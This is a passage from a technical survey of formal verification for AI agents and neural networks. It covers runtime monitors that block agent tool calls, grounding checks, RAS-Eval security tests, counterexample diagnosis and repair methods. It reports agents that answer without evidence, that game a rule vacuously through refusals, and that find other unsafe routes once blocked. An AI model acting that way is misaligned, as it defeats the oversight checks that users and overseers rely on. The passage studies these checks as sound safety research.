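| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.556 | 0.786 | 0.325 |

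Warnings raised compliance for five of the seven models, but they also lowered accuracy for five. The paper reports an average accuracy gain of 0.019, which comes entirely from Gemma-4-31B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost the most accuracy, perhaps because the warnings interrupted a method that broke the rules but gave correct answers. Soft-block lowered accuracy for every model.

After a call was refused with a warning about the order of calls, the models repeated it only about 1% of the time, so the drop in accuracy doesn't come from agents ignoring the warnings. Retries use up part of a limited budget of calls, which might explain some of the drop, but Elkoussy and Perez say they have no general account of when intervention helps.

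The paper also leaves unclear which ordering rules the program enforced. It defines the rule that the whole sequence must occur in order so that other calls are allowed in between. An agent that has gone wrong can always start again and make all the calls correctly, so this rule has no bad prefix and the program should never block a call because of it. Yet the program intervened 62,811 times in the sequence layer, so that layer must include stricter rules, such as "process a number before calling the sum tool" in the example above.

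Outside a benchmark, stopping a run can itself do harm, for example when an agent has taken money from one account and not yet paid it into another. Elkoussy and Perez point out that the right response may instead be to undo earlier steps or call in a person, but they tested neither.

### Training on the score

The compliance score gives credit for partly correct runs, so it can serve as a reward in reinforcement learning. Elkoussy and Perez trained the small model Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 300 short tasks built from 15 simplified templates. Half of the reward came from the compliance score, a quarter from answer correctness, and a quarter from similarity to the reference run.

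| Test tasks | Number | Compliance before → after | Correct answers before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained patterns with new numbers | 83 | 0.564 → 0.850 | 4.8% → 67.5% |
| Same, some with an extra call at the start or end | 100 | 0.619 → 0.769 | 12.0% → 46.0% |
| Two patterns left out of training | 39 | 0.628 → 0.803 | 7.7% → 46.2% |
| Trained patterns with new tool names | 39 | 0.647 → 0.772 | 23.1% → 61.5% |
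| Full benchmark | 360 | 0.562 → 0.775 | 13.4% → 57.2% |

The gains on new patterns and new tool names suggest that the model learned something about following procedures, beyond memorizing particular sequences. On the full benchmark, its average number of calls per run also fell from 50.5 to 9.1.

Elkoussy and Perez give the most emphasis to a group of benchmark tasks with no counterpart in training, where correct answers rose from 13.3% to 46.7%. But that group has only 30 tasks, all from one template, so the rise is from 4 correct answers to 14. They trained only one model, and the reward combined three components, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the temporal rules.

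Training also made the model worse at one pattern. On a small task with two nested loops, its correct answers fell from six out of seven to one. Elkoussy and Perez explain that the untrained model produced very short runs that happened to satisfy loose rules. This would account for its high compliance but not its correct answers. On the hardest version, with branches inside nested loops, the trained model still got no answers right.

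### Rules about evidence

Another kind of rule asks whether an answer rests on what the agent looked up. Let ent(a) be the set of file, function and class names in the answer a, and out(τ) the set of names that the agent saw in files it opened during the run τ. The *grounding rule* is

∀e ∈ ent(a): e ∈ out(τ).

To test it, Elkoussy and Perez asked three models 160 questions about where particular functions and classes are defined in 16 public Python projects, and collected 1,917 valid runs. In one run, a model had to find a function in the plotting library matplotlib. It listed three directories, then named a plausible but wrong location without opening any file, which violates the grounding rule.

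For every combination of model and prompt, at most 4.1% of answers were both correct and grounded. Under the ordinary prompt, Qwen3.5-397B answered 49.7% of the questions correctly, but none of those answers was grounded.

Elkoussy and Perez take this as a sign that models answer from memory, but their detailed results don't fit that explanation well. Models relying on memory should do best on famous projects, but the tested models answered 52.0% of the questions correctly for the least popular group of projects and 24.0% for the most popular. (The paper's main text describes the opposite trend.) A simpler explanation is that a directory listing often shows a file whose name reveals the answer. Listings don't count as evidence under the rule, so a correct guess based on one is classed as ungrounded.

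A stricter prompt told the models to answer only from files they had opened and to say "I don't know" otherwise. The share of grounded answers rose for all three models, but much of the rise was vacuous, because "I don't know" contains no names to check and so satisfies the rule automatically. Refusals made up 91.7% of the grounded answers from Qwen3.5-397B under this prompt, 71.4% of those from Gemma-4-31B and 16.0% of those from Qwen3.5-9B. Counting refusals separately would solve this.

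The rule can also hold for a wrong answer. Nearly half of the answers from Qwen3.5-9B were grounded but incorrect. Typically, the model opens a file and names it, although the function is somewhere else. The rule checks only that the agent has seen the names in its answer, not that the file supports the answer.

### Checking a plan before the agent acts

A log check can begin only after the agent has started acting, which may be too late if an action can't be undone. Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, check the agent's plan instead. A language model translates the written plan into input for NuSMV, the model checker described earlier. Each fact becomes a true-or-false variable, and each action becomes an update that takes effect only if its preconditions hold. A counter keeps the actions in the planned order. NuSMV then checks the formula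 F goal.

Suppose a plan for releasing software is *compile, deploy, test*, and deployment requires that the tests have passed. The tests have not yet run when the plan reaches *deploy*, so that step has no effect. The plan ends with the software tested but not deployed. This run violates F deployed (the software is eventually deployed), so NuSMV prints it as the counterexample.

Ramani and colleagues tried this on a simplified set of tasks from the planning benchmark PlanBench, where each plan is either valid or invalid. They also asked the same models to judge the plans directly.

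| Model | Method | No verdict | Correct among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | translation and NuSMV | 6.9% | 95.9% |
| GPT-5 | direct judgement | 0% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o | translation and NuSMV | 34.6% | 52.1% |
| GPT-4o | direct judgement | 0% | 80.4% |

The formal check was less accurate than asking the model directly. If missing verdicts count as errors, the check was about 89% accurate with GPT-5 and 34% with GPT-4o. NuSMV's reasoning is exact, but it applies to whatever the language model wrote, and Ramani and colleagues found that some of GPT-5's translations passed the check without fully reflecting the plan's intent. The method does give people a written model and a counterexample to inspect, which a bare "valid" doesn't provide.

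The formula F goal requires only that the goal hold at some point, so it accepts the plan *compile, test, deploy, roll back*, even though the software is no longer deployed at the end. F G goal would require the goal to hold at the end, since the last state repeats forever. Neither formula catches an unneeded action attempted without its precondition, because the model of the plan skips that action. A separate rule must require each action's precondition to hold when its turn comes.

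If a developer has fixed the agent's workflow in advance, nobody needs to translate a written plan. AgentProof, by Dantas and colleagues, extracts a graph of the possible steps from the agent's code and checks temporal rules on it. Of 18 workflows, 55% broke a rule that requires human approval. Checking took less than a second for graphs with up to 5,000 nodes. This method doesn't work for agents that decide their next step as they go, as most agents in realistic use do.

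### What the log leaves out

AgentLTL's record of a step doesn't include the model's reasoning. A rule can therefore require an agent to look up a drug's side effects before making a recommendation, but not to take the results into account. If one agent uses the results and another ignores them, their logs can be identical, in which case they get the same verdict. One benefit of this omission is that the verdict doesn't depend on whether the model's written reasoning accurately describes how it reached its decision.

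A log can also omit what a tool did. Suppose an agent is not allowed to create files outside its project folder. It calls a document-formatting tool that creates a file elsewhere but returns only "done". Neither the call nor the result shows that the file was created.

In *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling under Long-Horizon Context Tasks*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) present RAS-Eval. Its propositions can refer to tool calls and their results, as in AgentLTL, and also to the state of the computer, such as whether a file exists or contains a certain word. Recording the whole state after every step would be impractical, so RAS-Eval looks up only the facts that appear in the formulas.

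It then turns the finished run into a small model for nuXmv, a successor to NuSMV. Take a run in which the agent reads the file README.md once and the result contains "hello". The model has four states:

| State | What happens | Propositions about events |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing yet | all false |
| 1 | the agent calls *read* | *read called*, *path is README.md* |
| 2 | the tool returns its result | *read returned*, *result contains "hello"* |
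| 3, repeated forever | the run is over | all false |

Both F(read called ∧ path is README.md) and G(read returned → result contains "hello") hold. The model has only one path, so this check covers only the recorded run.

Fu and colleagues measured how much the extra observations matter on 800 tasks designed to provoke security violations. With observations throughout the run, RAS-Eval found a violation in 93.8% of the runs. With only the final state of the computer, the share fell to 73.9%, because some effects had disappeared by then. With only tool-call events, it was 47.0%. In one group of 200 tasks, every run contained a violation and the tool-call events revealed none of them. A tool-call log that shows no violations is therefore weak evidence that the agent committed none, unless its tools are known to have no hidden effects.

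RAS-Eval checks the computer's state only between tool calls, and only the parts its formulas mention, so it doesn't detect a file in a folder that no formula covers.

An alternative is to have another language model read the log and judge the run. Fu and colleagues reworded logs without changing the recorded actions and found that such a judge changed its security verdict in 25.4% of cases. RAS-Eval's verdicts never changed, because its formulas depend only on the recorded events and facts. This consistency doesn't show that the verdicts are correct, since a badly written formula gives the same wrong verdict every time. A language model wrote the 956 formulas that define successful completion of the ordinary tasks, and after spot checks Fu and colleagues corrected 128 of them, mostly because they were too strict.

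Fu and colleagues found that agents often violated security rules across the eight models and eight agent programs they tested. They also tried five defences on two of the models, but none covered every type of attack.

### Blocking unsafe actions and finishing the task

An agent can satisfy every rule of the form G ¬bad (bad never happens) without finishing its task, as Mistral 7B did on the frozen lake. Finishing is a separate requirement, F done (the task is eventually done), and blocking an action does not help the agent meet it.

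Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies on specifying and enforcing rules for language-model agents. They use the *safe success rate*, the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly while its trace satisfies the safety property. One study in the review measured it for agents that handle customer transactions. Blocking stopped up to 94% of the unsafe actions, but in most settings the safe success rate stayed below 5%. Blocked agents often found another unsafe way to proceed.

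The evidence for this gap is thin, since it comes from a single study on one benchmark. The reviewers consider the study's risk of bias moderate and call for replication. They also rated their nine principal claims with GRADE, a standard system for rating the certainty of evidence. Two claims received "moderate" and seven received "very low", the lowest grade, which means that further studies are likely to give substantially different figures. The review is also incomplete, since a repeat search found ten eligible papers that the first search had missed.

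AgentLTL's soft-block results point in the same direction, although its rules concern procedure and not safety.

Agent-C, another system in the review, may avoid the loss by intervening while the model is still writing a tool call and making it produce one that the rules permit. According to Dantas and colleagues, this raised GPT-5's compliance from 83.7% to 100% and its task performance from 66.1% to 70.6%. The agent may be able to carry on with the task because it gets a permitted next step instead of a refusal. Agent-C was tested in closed domains, where someone could list the permitted actions and write rules for all of them.

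## Finding the cause of a counterexample

When a trace violates a formula, the fault may lie outside the policy. The model may contain a step that the real system can't take, the formula may forbid acceptable behaviour, or the engineer may have left out an assumption about the environment.

| Where the fault lies | Test | Example from the toy controller |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Replay the inputs on the real network and simulator | In a good network, the controller holds the rate forever |
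| Model | Check each step of the trace against the real system | A model that ignores the previous action allows good/up, good/up |
| Formula | Ask a domain expert whether the behaviour is wrong | G(good → F up) fails if the network turns bad and stays bad |
| Missing assumption | Ask whether the environment can behave this way | F up fails if the network is never good |

Replay is usually the test that takes the least effort. We feed the policy the inputs from the trace and compare its actions with those in the trace. If an action differs, the checker analysed something other than the deployed policy, such as a table extracted from it. If the actions agree but the simulator moves to a different state, the fault is in the model of the environment.

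Although a lasso is infinite, we only have to replay it until a complete state recurs. Given the inputs bad, good, good, good, good, the toy controller outputs *down*, *up*, *hold*, *hold*, *hold*. Its last two states are both (good, previous *hold*), which confirms the loop.

A missing assumption is the easiest diagnosis to misuse, because a strong enough assumption makes any counterexample disappear. Each added assumption therefore needs its own evidence. The toy model satisfies F good → F up, which assumes that the network is good at some point, and measurements of the network could support that assumption.

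It also helps to check that the trace really violates the formula. *Scaling Model Checking for DNN Analysis via State-Space Reduction and Input Segmentation* (Naseer, Hasan and Shafique, 2023) presents FANNet+, which checks neural networks with the model checker nuXmv. The paper reports a violation in an ACAS Xu collision-avoidance network for which two other verifiers, Reluplex and Marabou, found none. The property requires that the network not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and flying the same way more slowly.

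The property's input condition limits the angle to the other aircraft to between −0.06 and 0.06 radians, but the published counterexample has an angle of 3. The other aircraft would then be almost directly behind and falling back, so "clear of conflict" would be sensible advice. Naseer and colleagues say they confirmed the counterexample with Marabou's Python interface, but running the network on this input can't show that the input meets the condition. The 3 may be a misprint, but the input as published doesn't violate the property.

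### Removing spurious traces automatically

*Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement* (CEGAR) automates the test for a faulty model. It starts with a coarse over-approximation and adds detail only where a spurious trace shows the need for it:

1. Check the formula on the coarse model. If it holds there, it also holds for the detailed system, and the procedure stops.
2. Otherwise, replay the counterexample on the detailed system. If the replay succeeds, the counterexample is genuine, and the procedure stops.
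3. If the replay fails, find the first step that the detailed system can't take. Split the coarse state at that step so that the trace is no longer possible, and start again.

The earlier two-state model of the toy controller gave the spurious counterexample bad/down, good/up, good/up to the formula G(up → X ¬up). Replaying it on the real controller fails at the third step, where the controller holds the rate instead of raising it. We therefore split "good" into "good after *up*" and "good otherwise". In the new three-state model, the controller always holds or lowers the rate after raising it, so the formula is true.

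For the keep-raising requirement, the three-state model still allows the other spurious trace from earlier, bad/down, good/hold, good/hold, and so on. Its replay fails at the second step, so we split "good otherwise" into "good after *down*" and "good after *hold*". The checker now returns the lasso we saw earlier, which passes the replay. We did not need, for either check, the toy example's full six-state model, which also records the previous action when the network is bad.

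The procedure always stops on a finite system, because it can only split finitely many states, but with real-valued inputs it may keep splitting forever. The review *Model checking deep neural networks* describes applying the method to the network's representation. For example, a verifier can merge neurons to get a smaller network that over-approximates the original, then separate some of them again when a counterexample does not reproduce when replayed on the original network.

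CEGAR takes the detailed system as correct, so it can't detect errors in a simulator.

### Real-number proofs and floating-point execution

Many verifiers treat a network's weights and inputs as real numbers, but the deployed network computes with floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits. The computer rounds after each operation, so the result can depend on the order of the operations. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000, so (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. If this were the output of the congestion controller Aurora, the first order would leave the sending rate unchanged and the second would raise it.

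Rounding errors are normally much smaller and matter only when the network is close to changing its decision. Solvers often return such borderline inputs, because solutions to linear constraints tend to lie at the edge of the permitted region. A solver looking for an output r ≤ 0 may find an input where r is exactly 0. On replay, the network may output 0.0000001, and the violation disappears. Conversely, a proof that r > 0 in real arithmetic doesn't rule out a rounded output of 0.

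Solvers can also introduce errors. In the earlier encoding of a ReLU neuron, a variable δ must be 0 or 1, and the neuron's output is at most u·δ. Solvers for such problems usually accept values very close to whole numbers. If a solver accepts δ = 0.000001 as 0 and u is 1,000, a neuron that should output 0 can output 0.001.

One remedy is to prove the requirement with a margin. If rounding changes r by at most 0.001, then a proof that r > 0.001 in real arithmetic also covers the deployed network. The required margin depends on the software and hardware, because they determine the order of operations. In a closed loop, the margin has to hold at every step, since one different action changes all later inputs.

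### Marking the events that matter

Genuine counterexamples often contain many irrelevant steps. For a safety property, we can cut everything after the first violation. We can then remove earlier inputs, rerunning the policy each time because its actions may change. Suppose the toy violates its five-step deadline when the network conditions are B G B B G G G G G G (B for bad, G for good). It still violates the deadline without the first three steps. If we remove one more good step, the violation disappears, so the remaining seven steps are all needed.

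A short trace can still contain dozens of signals. In *Explaining a Counterexample Using Causality*, Beer, Ben-David and colleagues (2009) use red dots to mark the entries responsible for the violation. An entry is the value of one proposition at one step, and it is *critical* if changing it alone removes the violation. Some violations have no critical entry. For example, G(a ∧ b ∧ c) fails if a, b and c are all false at the first step, and correcting only one of them doesn't remove the violation.

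Beer and colleagues therefore adapt a definition by Halpern and Pearl, under which an entry is a *cause* if some change to other entries would make it critical. In the example, a becomes critical once b and c are true, so all three are causes. Finding the exact set of causes is NP-complete, so their tool, part of IBM's model checker RuleBase, uses an approximation whose running time grows linearly with the length of the trace and the size of the formula. They report that the tool's results matched users' intuition on all their real-life examples.

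The changed toy lowers the rate in a good network after an *up*. Its trace bad/down, good/up, good/down violates the no-reduction requirement, and the causes are *good* and *down* at the third step. Changing either removes the violation, but the controller can only change *down*. The method uses only the trace and the formula, not the system that produced the trace, so it doesn't show which rule is at fault.

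Under the definition, the violation in the original toy's lasso has no cause. The keep-raising requirement is equivalent to G F(bad ∨ up), which depends only on what happens infinitely often, so changing a single entry can't affect whether it holds, whatever else we change. We can find a cause by treating the loop as a unit, so that changing *hold* to *up* in its one state changes every repetition.

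Later work handles infinite traces more generally. *Causality for General LTL-definable Properties* (Caltais, Guetlein and Leue, 2019) describes counterexamples, including lassos, by formulas about the order of events. *Synthesis of Temporal Causality* (Finkbeiner, Frenkel and colleagues, 2024) gives an algorithm that constructs the cause as an automaton. This cause is itself a temporal property and can cover infinitely many steps, for example "from some step on, the network is always good". *Counterfactual Explanations for MITL Violations* (Finkbeiner, Jahn and Siber, 2024) extends explanations of this kind to a logic with clock time.

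### Minimal explanations for finite traces

*Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (Fionda, Ielo and Ricca, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of explanation for a violation. A *sufficient reason* is a set of entries that guarantees the violation whatever the rest of the trace contains. A *minimal change* is a set of entries that, if flipped, would make the trace satisfy the formula. Neither set may contain an unnecessary entry.

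Let the changed toy run for two more steps:

bad/down, good/up, good/down, good/up, good/down

The no-reduction requirement now fails at the third and fifth steps. Each failure has its own sufficient reason, consisting of *good* and *down* at that step. A minimal change reverses one entry from each pair, which gives four possibilities. With N separate violations of this kind, there are N sufficient reasons and 2ᴺ minimal changes, so a list of reasons is much easier to read than a list of changes.

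Fionda and colleagues prove that minimal changes are the same as the causes that Meng and Alrajeh defined in 2025. In *Revisiting Causality of Violations to LTL Formulae in Counterexamples*, Meng suggests that such causes could help repair specifications that no controller can satisfy.

Meng and Alrajeh's tool tries sets of increasing size. On a test family with N violations, it exceeded a ten-second limit for every N above 4, even when it had to find only one minimal change. Fionda and colleagues' tool listed every minimal change for N up to 12, where there are 4,096.

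They also tested their tool on 3,422 traces from six real logs, five from administrative processes and one about sepsis patients. Another program had learned the formulas from the same logs. Within ten seconds of computing time, the tool found every explanation for about 30% of the traces. It took 0.09 seconds on average to find the first sufficient reason and about one second to find the first minimal change.

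Where the search finished, the median sufficient reason had 4 to 6 entries, depending on the log, and the median minimal change had 12 to 20. One log had a median of 177 sufficient reasons per trace, so someone would still have to choose which to read. The experiments measured speed and size but didn't test whether the explanations help people find faults. A minimal change may result in a trace that the system can't produce, because the method lets every entry change freely.

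### Changing the requirement to explain the trace

Caldas and colleagues keep the trace fixed and change the requirement. Their tool makes small changes to the numbers and connectives in the formula, checks each version against the trace and uses a decision tree to summarise which changes remove the violation.

One of Caldas and colleagues' requirements applies when another vehicle is close by and between 0.5 and 3.5 metres to the side. The car must then increase the sideways gap to more than 1 metre within a second. One recording violates this requirement but would satisfy it if the upper limit were 2.8 metres instead of 3.5. The violation therefore depends on moments when the other vehicle is between 2.8 and 3.5 metres to the side, so engineers can examine those moments. Caldas and colleagues stress that such changes are meant to help find the cause, not to recommend weakening the requirement.

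The same idea helps with the toy's five-step deadline. If a controller holds the rate exactly five times between increases, extending the deadline to six steps removes the violation, so five may be too short. With the original toy in a network that stays good, the deadline needed to remove the violation grows with the length of the log, which suggests that the controller is stuck.

Caldas and colleagues ran 34 experiments on 17 violations from two automotive systems and one robotic system. In 29 of them, the diagnosis agreed with an expert's. An earlier tool could handle only some of the requirements. The search doesn't always finish within its time limit, mostly because checking each changed formula is slow. For two requirements, an STL monitor gave the same diagnoses and ran each check 100 to 1,000 times faster, but it accepts a less expressive language.

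### From the trace to a faulty rule

We can find which of the toy's rules causes the lasso by changing one rule at a time and rerunning the controller. The table shows what happens when the network is good at every step after the first.

| Changed rule | New action | Result | Keep-raising requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| bad network | hold or up | the controller ends up holding forever | violated |
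| good after *down* | hold | the controller holds forever | violated |
| good after *down* | down | the controller lowers the rate forever | violated |
| good after *up* | up | the controller raises the rate at every good step | satisfied |
| good after *hold* | up | the controller alternates between *up* and *hold* | satisfied |

Changing either of the last two rules to *down* would also satisfy the keep-raising requirement but would violate the no-reduction requirement. The trace therefore leaves two candidate repairs and doesn't show which is better.

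A second counterexample could decide between these repairs. Suppose the controller could also start in a good network with *hold* as its previous action. The original toy would choose *hold* from the first step and never use the rule for "good after *up*". Changing that rule wouldn't help, so the only single-rule repair left would be to change the rule for "good after *hold*".

### What many counterexamples show together

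More counterexamples don't always add information. Every lasso that violates the toy's keep-raising requirement ends in the same one-state loop, so a thousand of them would still reveal only one fault. For a neural network, though, a varied collection can show which inputs matter and which mistakes are common.

In *FANNet*, Naseer, Minhas and colleagues (2019) tried this on a network that distinguishes two types of leukaemia, ALL and AML, from five genetic measurements. The network has one hidden layer of 20 neurons and diagnosed 94% of the 34 test patients correctly. For each correctly diagnosed patient, FANNet lets the measurements change by whole percentages up to a limit, and nuXmv searches for a combination of changes, called a noise vector, that alters the diagnosis. FANNet lowers the limit until no such vector exists for any patient, and this final limit is the network's *noise tolerance*.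 To collect more counterexamples, it excludes each one it has found and searches again.

FANNet uses separate states for each noise vector. With four noisy inputs and changes of up to 10%, there are 21⁴ = 194,481 vectors and 388,963 states. Its successor, FANNet+, stores the noise in variables and needs only three states, one each for the start, a correct answer and a wrong answer. Checks ran up to 8,000 times faster, which left time to collect many more counterexamples. Naseer and colleagues used FANNet+ on the leukaemia network and on a heart-disease network with three hidden layers, where they added noise to four of the 13 inputs.

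| Network | Largest change to each noisy input | Patients whose diagnosis can change |
|---|---|---|
| Leukaemia | 11% | 0 of 32 |
| Leukaemia | 20% | 3 of 32 |
| Leukaemia | 30% | 5 of 32 |
| Leukaemia | 40% | 8 of 32 |
| Heart disease | 2% | 5 of 36 |
| Heart disease | 5% | 8 of 36 |
| Heart disease | 10% | 13 of 36 |

The noise tolerance is 11% for leukaemia and below 1% for heart disease. Each figure is for the patient in that group whose diagnosis changes with the least noise, and most patients' diagnoses withstand much more. The analysis covers only whole percentages, so a change of 10.5% could in principle still alter a leukaemia diagnosis.

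The collected vectors also suggested which inputs are sensitive. FANNet found no counterexample that increased the leukaemia network's input i₅, so this input appeared completely insensitive to increases. FANNet+ collected more vectors and found some such counterexamples, although they were rare.

A third use is to detect bias towards a class. Noise often changed a diagnosis from AML to ALL, but rarely from ALL to AML. Naseer and colleagues think the training data are the likely reason, since about 70% of the samples were ALL. In the heart-disease data, where the larger class made up 55%, mistakes occurred in both directions, though more often towards the larger class.

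The evidence for this explanation is weak because it comes from only two networks, and the study didn't retrain either of them on balanced data. At 40% noise, all the leukaemia counterexamples come from the same eight patients, however many vectors the tool collects. A few AML patients who happen to be near the decision boundary could produce the same pattern.

### Why a solver's counterexamples are not a random sample

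A solver returns the first violation its search reaches, and the search order does not depend on how often each failure occurs in use. Excluding a noise vector rules out only that vector, so the next one found may differ from it by a single percentage point. The collection of vectors stops when time runs out.

Suppose an input has 1,000 failures with positive noise and 1,000 with negative noise. A solver that tries positive values first will list all the positive failures before any negative one. If we stop it after 500 failures, the input will appear insensitive to negative noise, even though negative noise causes just as many failures. This may have happened with i₅.

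Sampling the inputs at regular intervals can miss small regions of failure. Naseer and colleagues tried this on four properties of the ACAS Xu networks and found no violations, although Reluplex found violations of one of those properties in 40 of the 45 networks.

A single query could have tested the claim about i₅ without a large collection. With the noise on i₅ constrained to be positive, the solver would either find a counterexample or prove that none exists within the chosen limits. Estimating how often the network fails in use requires random samples, as it does with falsification.

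## Repairing a learned system with counterexamples

Once diagnosis shows that the fault lies in the policy, engineers can change the policy and check it again. They repeat this with each new counterexample until every formula holds or they run out of time. Programmers fix ordinary software similarly, but they can usually see which line to edit. In a neural network, each weight affects the output for many inputs, so removing one violation can create another elsewhere.

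The toy controller has the same problem, even though it is only a table. Several single-rule changes from the previous section would make it satisfy its keep-raising requirement, and the next table compares three of them. The last column is for the formula G(up → X ¬up), which the original controller satisfies.

| Changed rule | New action | No-reduction | Keep-raising | Never raises twice in a row |
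|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | holds | violated | holds |
| good after *hold* | up | holds | holds | holds |
| good after *up* | up | holds | holds | violated |
| good after *up* | down | violated | holds | holds |

If we change "good after *hold*" to *up*, k-induction with k = 2 proves the keep-raising requirement. A solution to the query would be two consecutive states in which the network is good and the controller doesn't raise the rate. After the change, the only state of this kind is (good, previous *up*), where the controller holds. In the next state, either the network is bad or the controller raises the rate, so the query has no solution.

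Changing "good after *up*" to *down* would also satisfy the failed formula, but it would break the no-reduction requirement. Engineers therefore have to recheck every formula after each repair, not just the one that failed.

For this second repair, k-induction can't prove the keep-raising requirement at any k, because its query may start in (good, previous *hold*), where the controller would still hold forever. The repaired controller never reaches that state, so a search of the reachable states does prove the requirement.

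A correct repair sometimes has to break a formula that held before. The original toy system satisfied the stability requirement F G good → F G hold, which conflicts with the keep-raising requirement whenever the network can stay good. Every successful repair must therefore violate the stability requirement, and someone has to decide which of the two to keep.

### Adding failing situations to the training data

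A simple way to change a network is to train it on the situation where it failed. Including similar situations helps, because the network may otherwise learn the right answer for one input and still fail on nearby inputs. Boetius and Leue (2024) note that other methods train the network under explicit constraints or give it a specialised architecture.

Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, retrained TaxiNet, the Boeing network that estimates an aircraft's position from camera images. They used the falsification toolkit VerifAI with a flight simulator. The requirement, in metric temporal logic, was

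F[0,10] G(distance from the centre line ≤ 1.5 m),

so the plane had to come within 1.5 metres of the line in the first ten seconds and stay there until the 30-second run ended. The test scenario varied the time of day, the clouds, the rain, and the plane's starting position and heading.

The original network failed in nearly half of about 4,000 random runs. When Fremont and colleagues replaced its estimates with the true values and repeated the failed runs, every run satisfied the formula, so the network was at fault, not the steering controller. Plotting the results against each condition showed that the network did badly in the dim light of early morning and failed around 1,450 metres along the runway, where a crossing runway hides the markings. Its performance also varied erratically on clear afternoons until the researchers switched off the plane's shadow in the simulator.

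They then drew new training images from the test scenario, keeping the training set the same size.

| Training images | Runs that satisfy the formula | Runs that leave the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random sample of the scenario | 82% | 3.9% |
| Evenly spread sample of the scenario | 83% | 0.6% |

The counterexamples showed gaps in the original set, but the new sets were not made up of counterexamples. A broader set filled most of the gaps. Performance no longer depended on the time of day or the clouds, but the network still failed at the crossing, which takes up only a small part of the runway. To fix that failure, Fremont and colleagues changed the scenario so that the plane starts between 1,200 and 1,600 metres more often. In a training set of fixed size, the extra images of the crossing replace images of other places, so this kind of repair could make the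 network worse on the rest of the runway.

Although the overall percentages improved, the repaired network may fail in some situations that the original handled well. To find these regressions, a team would have to run both networks from the same starting situations and compare the results one by one.

### Refining the abstraction on which the policy is trained

Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, described in the previous section, makes a model more detailed while the policy stays the same. Jin, Tian and colleagues, in *Trainify* (2022), change both together. They divide the state space into boxes and give the network the limits of the current box instead of the exact state. The network therefore chooses a single action for the whole box, and the model doesn't have to estimate the choice from sample points. The loop has four steps:

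1. Train the network on the current boxes.
2. Build a transition system from the boxes, over-approximating where each action can lead.
3. Check the formulas, and stop if they all hold.
4. Otherwise, split the boxes where a formula fails and return to step 1.

Trainify splits a box only along the variables that appear in the formula. Suppose a car has to reach a hilltop, and the formula for this requirement fails in a box with positions from 0 to 0.2 and speeds from 0 to 0.02. Only the position appears in the formula, so Trainify splits the box into one with positions from 0 to 0.1 and another with positions from 0.1 to 0.2, and both keep the original range of speeds. Halving all n variables would produce 2ⁿ boxes each time.

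Jin and colleagues split a box without first testing whether the counterexample is spurious. Smaller boxes may remove the false path behind a spurious counterexample, and they let the network choose different actions in the two halves if the counterexample is genuine. Because the method skips this test, some rounds of training may be unnecessary.

The formulas are in ACTL, the part of CTL that allows "on every path" but not "on some path". Its formulas AG p and AF p mean the same as G p and F p in LTL. The experiments covered six control tasks, with 16 combinations of network and requirement. For comparison, Jin and colleagues trained the same networks in the ordinary way and checked them with another verifier, Verisig 2.0. The table shows one requirement for each task.

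| Task | Requirement | Trainify | Ordinary training, checked by Verisig | Violations in simulations of the ordinary policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | always reaches the hilltop | proved | proved | 0 |
| Pendulum | angle stays within a quarter turn of upright | proved | not supported | 0 |
| Cart with a pole | pole stays up for n steps | proved | not supported | 12 |
| B1 | always reaches the target | proved | proved | 0 |
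| B2 | always reaches the target | proved | inconclusive | 27 and 23 (two networks) |
| Tora | stays in the safe region for n steps | proved | proved | 0 |

Trainify's policies satisfied the requirement in all 16 cases, while Verisig proved only 8 for the ordinary policies. That difference overstates the benefit of the training method, because Verisig couldn't handle the type of requirement in six of the other eight cases and reached no verdict in two. Simulation found violations in three of those eight. Trainify's clearer advantage is that checking takes about the same time for large and small networks. Checking the hilltop requirement for the larger mountain-car network took 29 seconds with Trainify, compared with 3,709 seconds for Verisig on the ordinary policy.

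Trainify's average rewards were close to those of ordinary training and were lower only on B2 (−29 against −26 for one network, −27 against −24 for the other). B2 is also where the ordinary policies missed the target, so Trainify's reward may be lower there because its policies always reach it. Trainify needs a known environment without randomness, and Jin and colleagues tested it only on tasks with few variables.

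A policy can also train on boxes without this loop. Tian, Zhi and colleagues (2022) divide the space evenly before training and keep the boxes fixed (*Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training*). This makes the reachable states easier to calculate, but the engineer has to choose the size of the boxes in advance.

### Penalising violations in the reward

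Yang and colleagues' Reintrainer framework keeps the exact state as input and changes the reward. When a check fails, it measures how far the network is from satisfying the requirement. Suppose the output must be above 0 for every positive input. If a search shows that the network only guarantees an output above −5, the gap is 5. If a later check shows that it guarantees an output above −2, the gap has shrunk to 2, although the verdict is still "violated".

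Reintrainer then lowers the reward for each training step that violates the requirement. The penalty grows with the gap and with how deep the state lies inside the region where the requirement applies. If the requirement covers several steps, earlier steps that led to the violation also lose some reward. The requirements are conditions on inputs and outputs over up to k steps, written in a language called DRLP rather than in LTL.

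Yang and colleagues compared the final policies with those from Trainify and from ordinary training. Each cell gives the verdict and the average reward over 100 episodes.

| Task | Reintrainer | Trainify | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | proved, −101.92 | violated, −103.81 | violated, −103.82 |
| Cart with a pole | proved, 500 | violated, 500 | violated, 500 |
| Pendulum | proved, −132.88 | proved, −328.86 | proved, −142.90 |
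| B1 | proved, −119.14 | proved, −122.00 | proved, −122.00 |
| B2 | proved, −20.77 | proved, −23.72 | proved, −20.85 |
| Tora (two networks) | proved, −50 | violated, −50 | violated, −50 |

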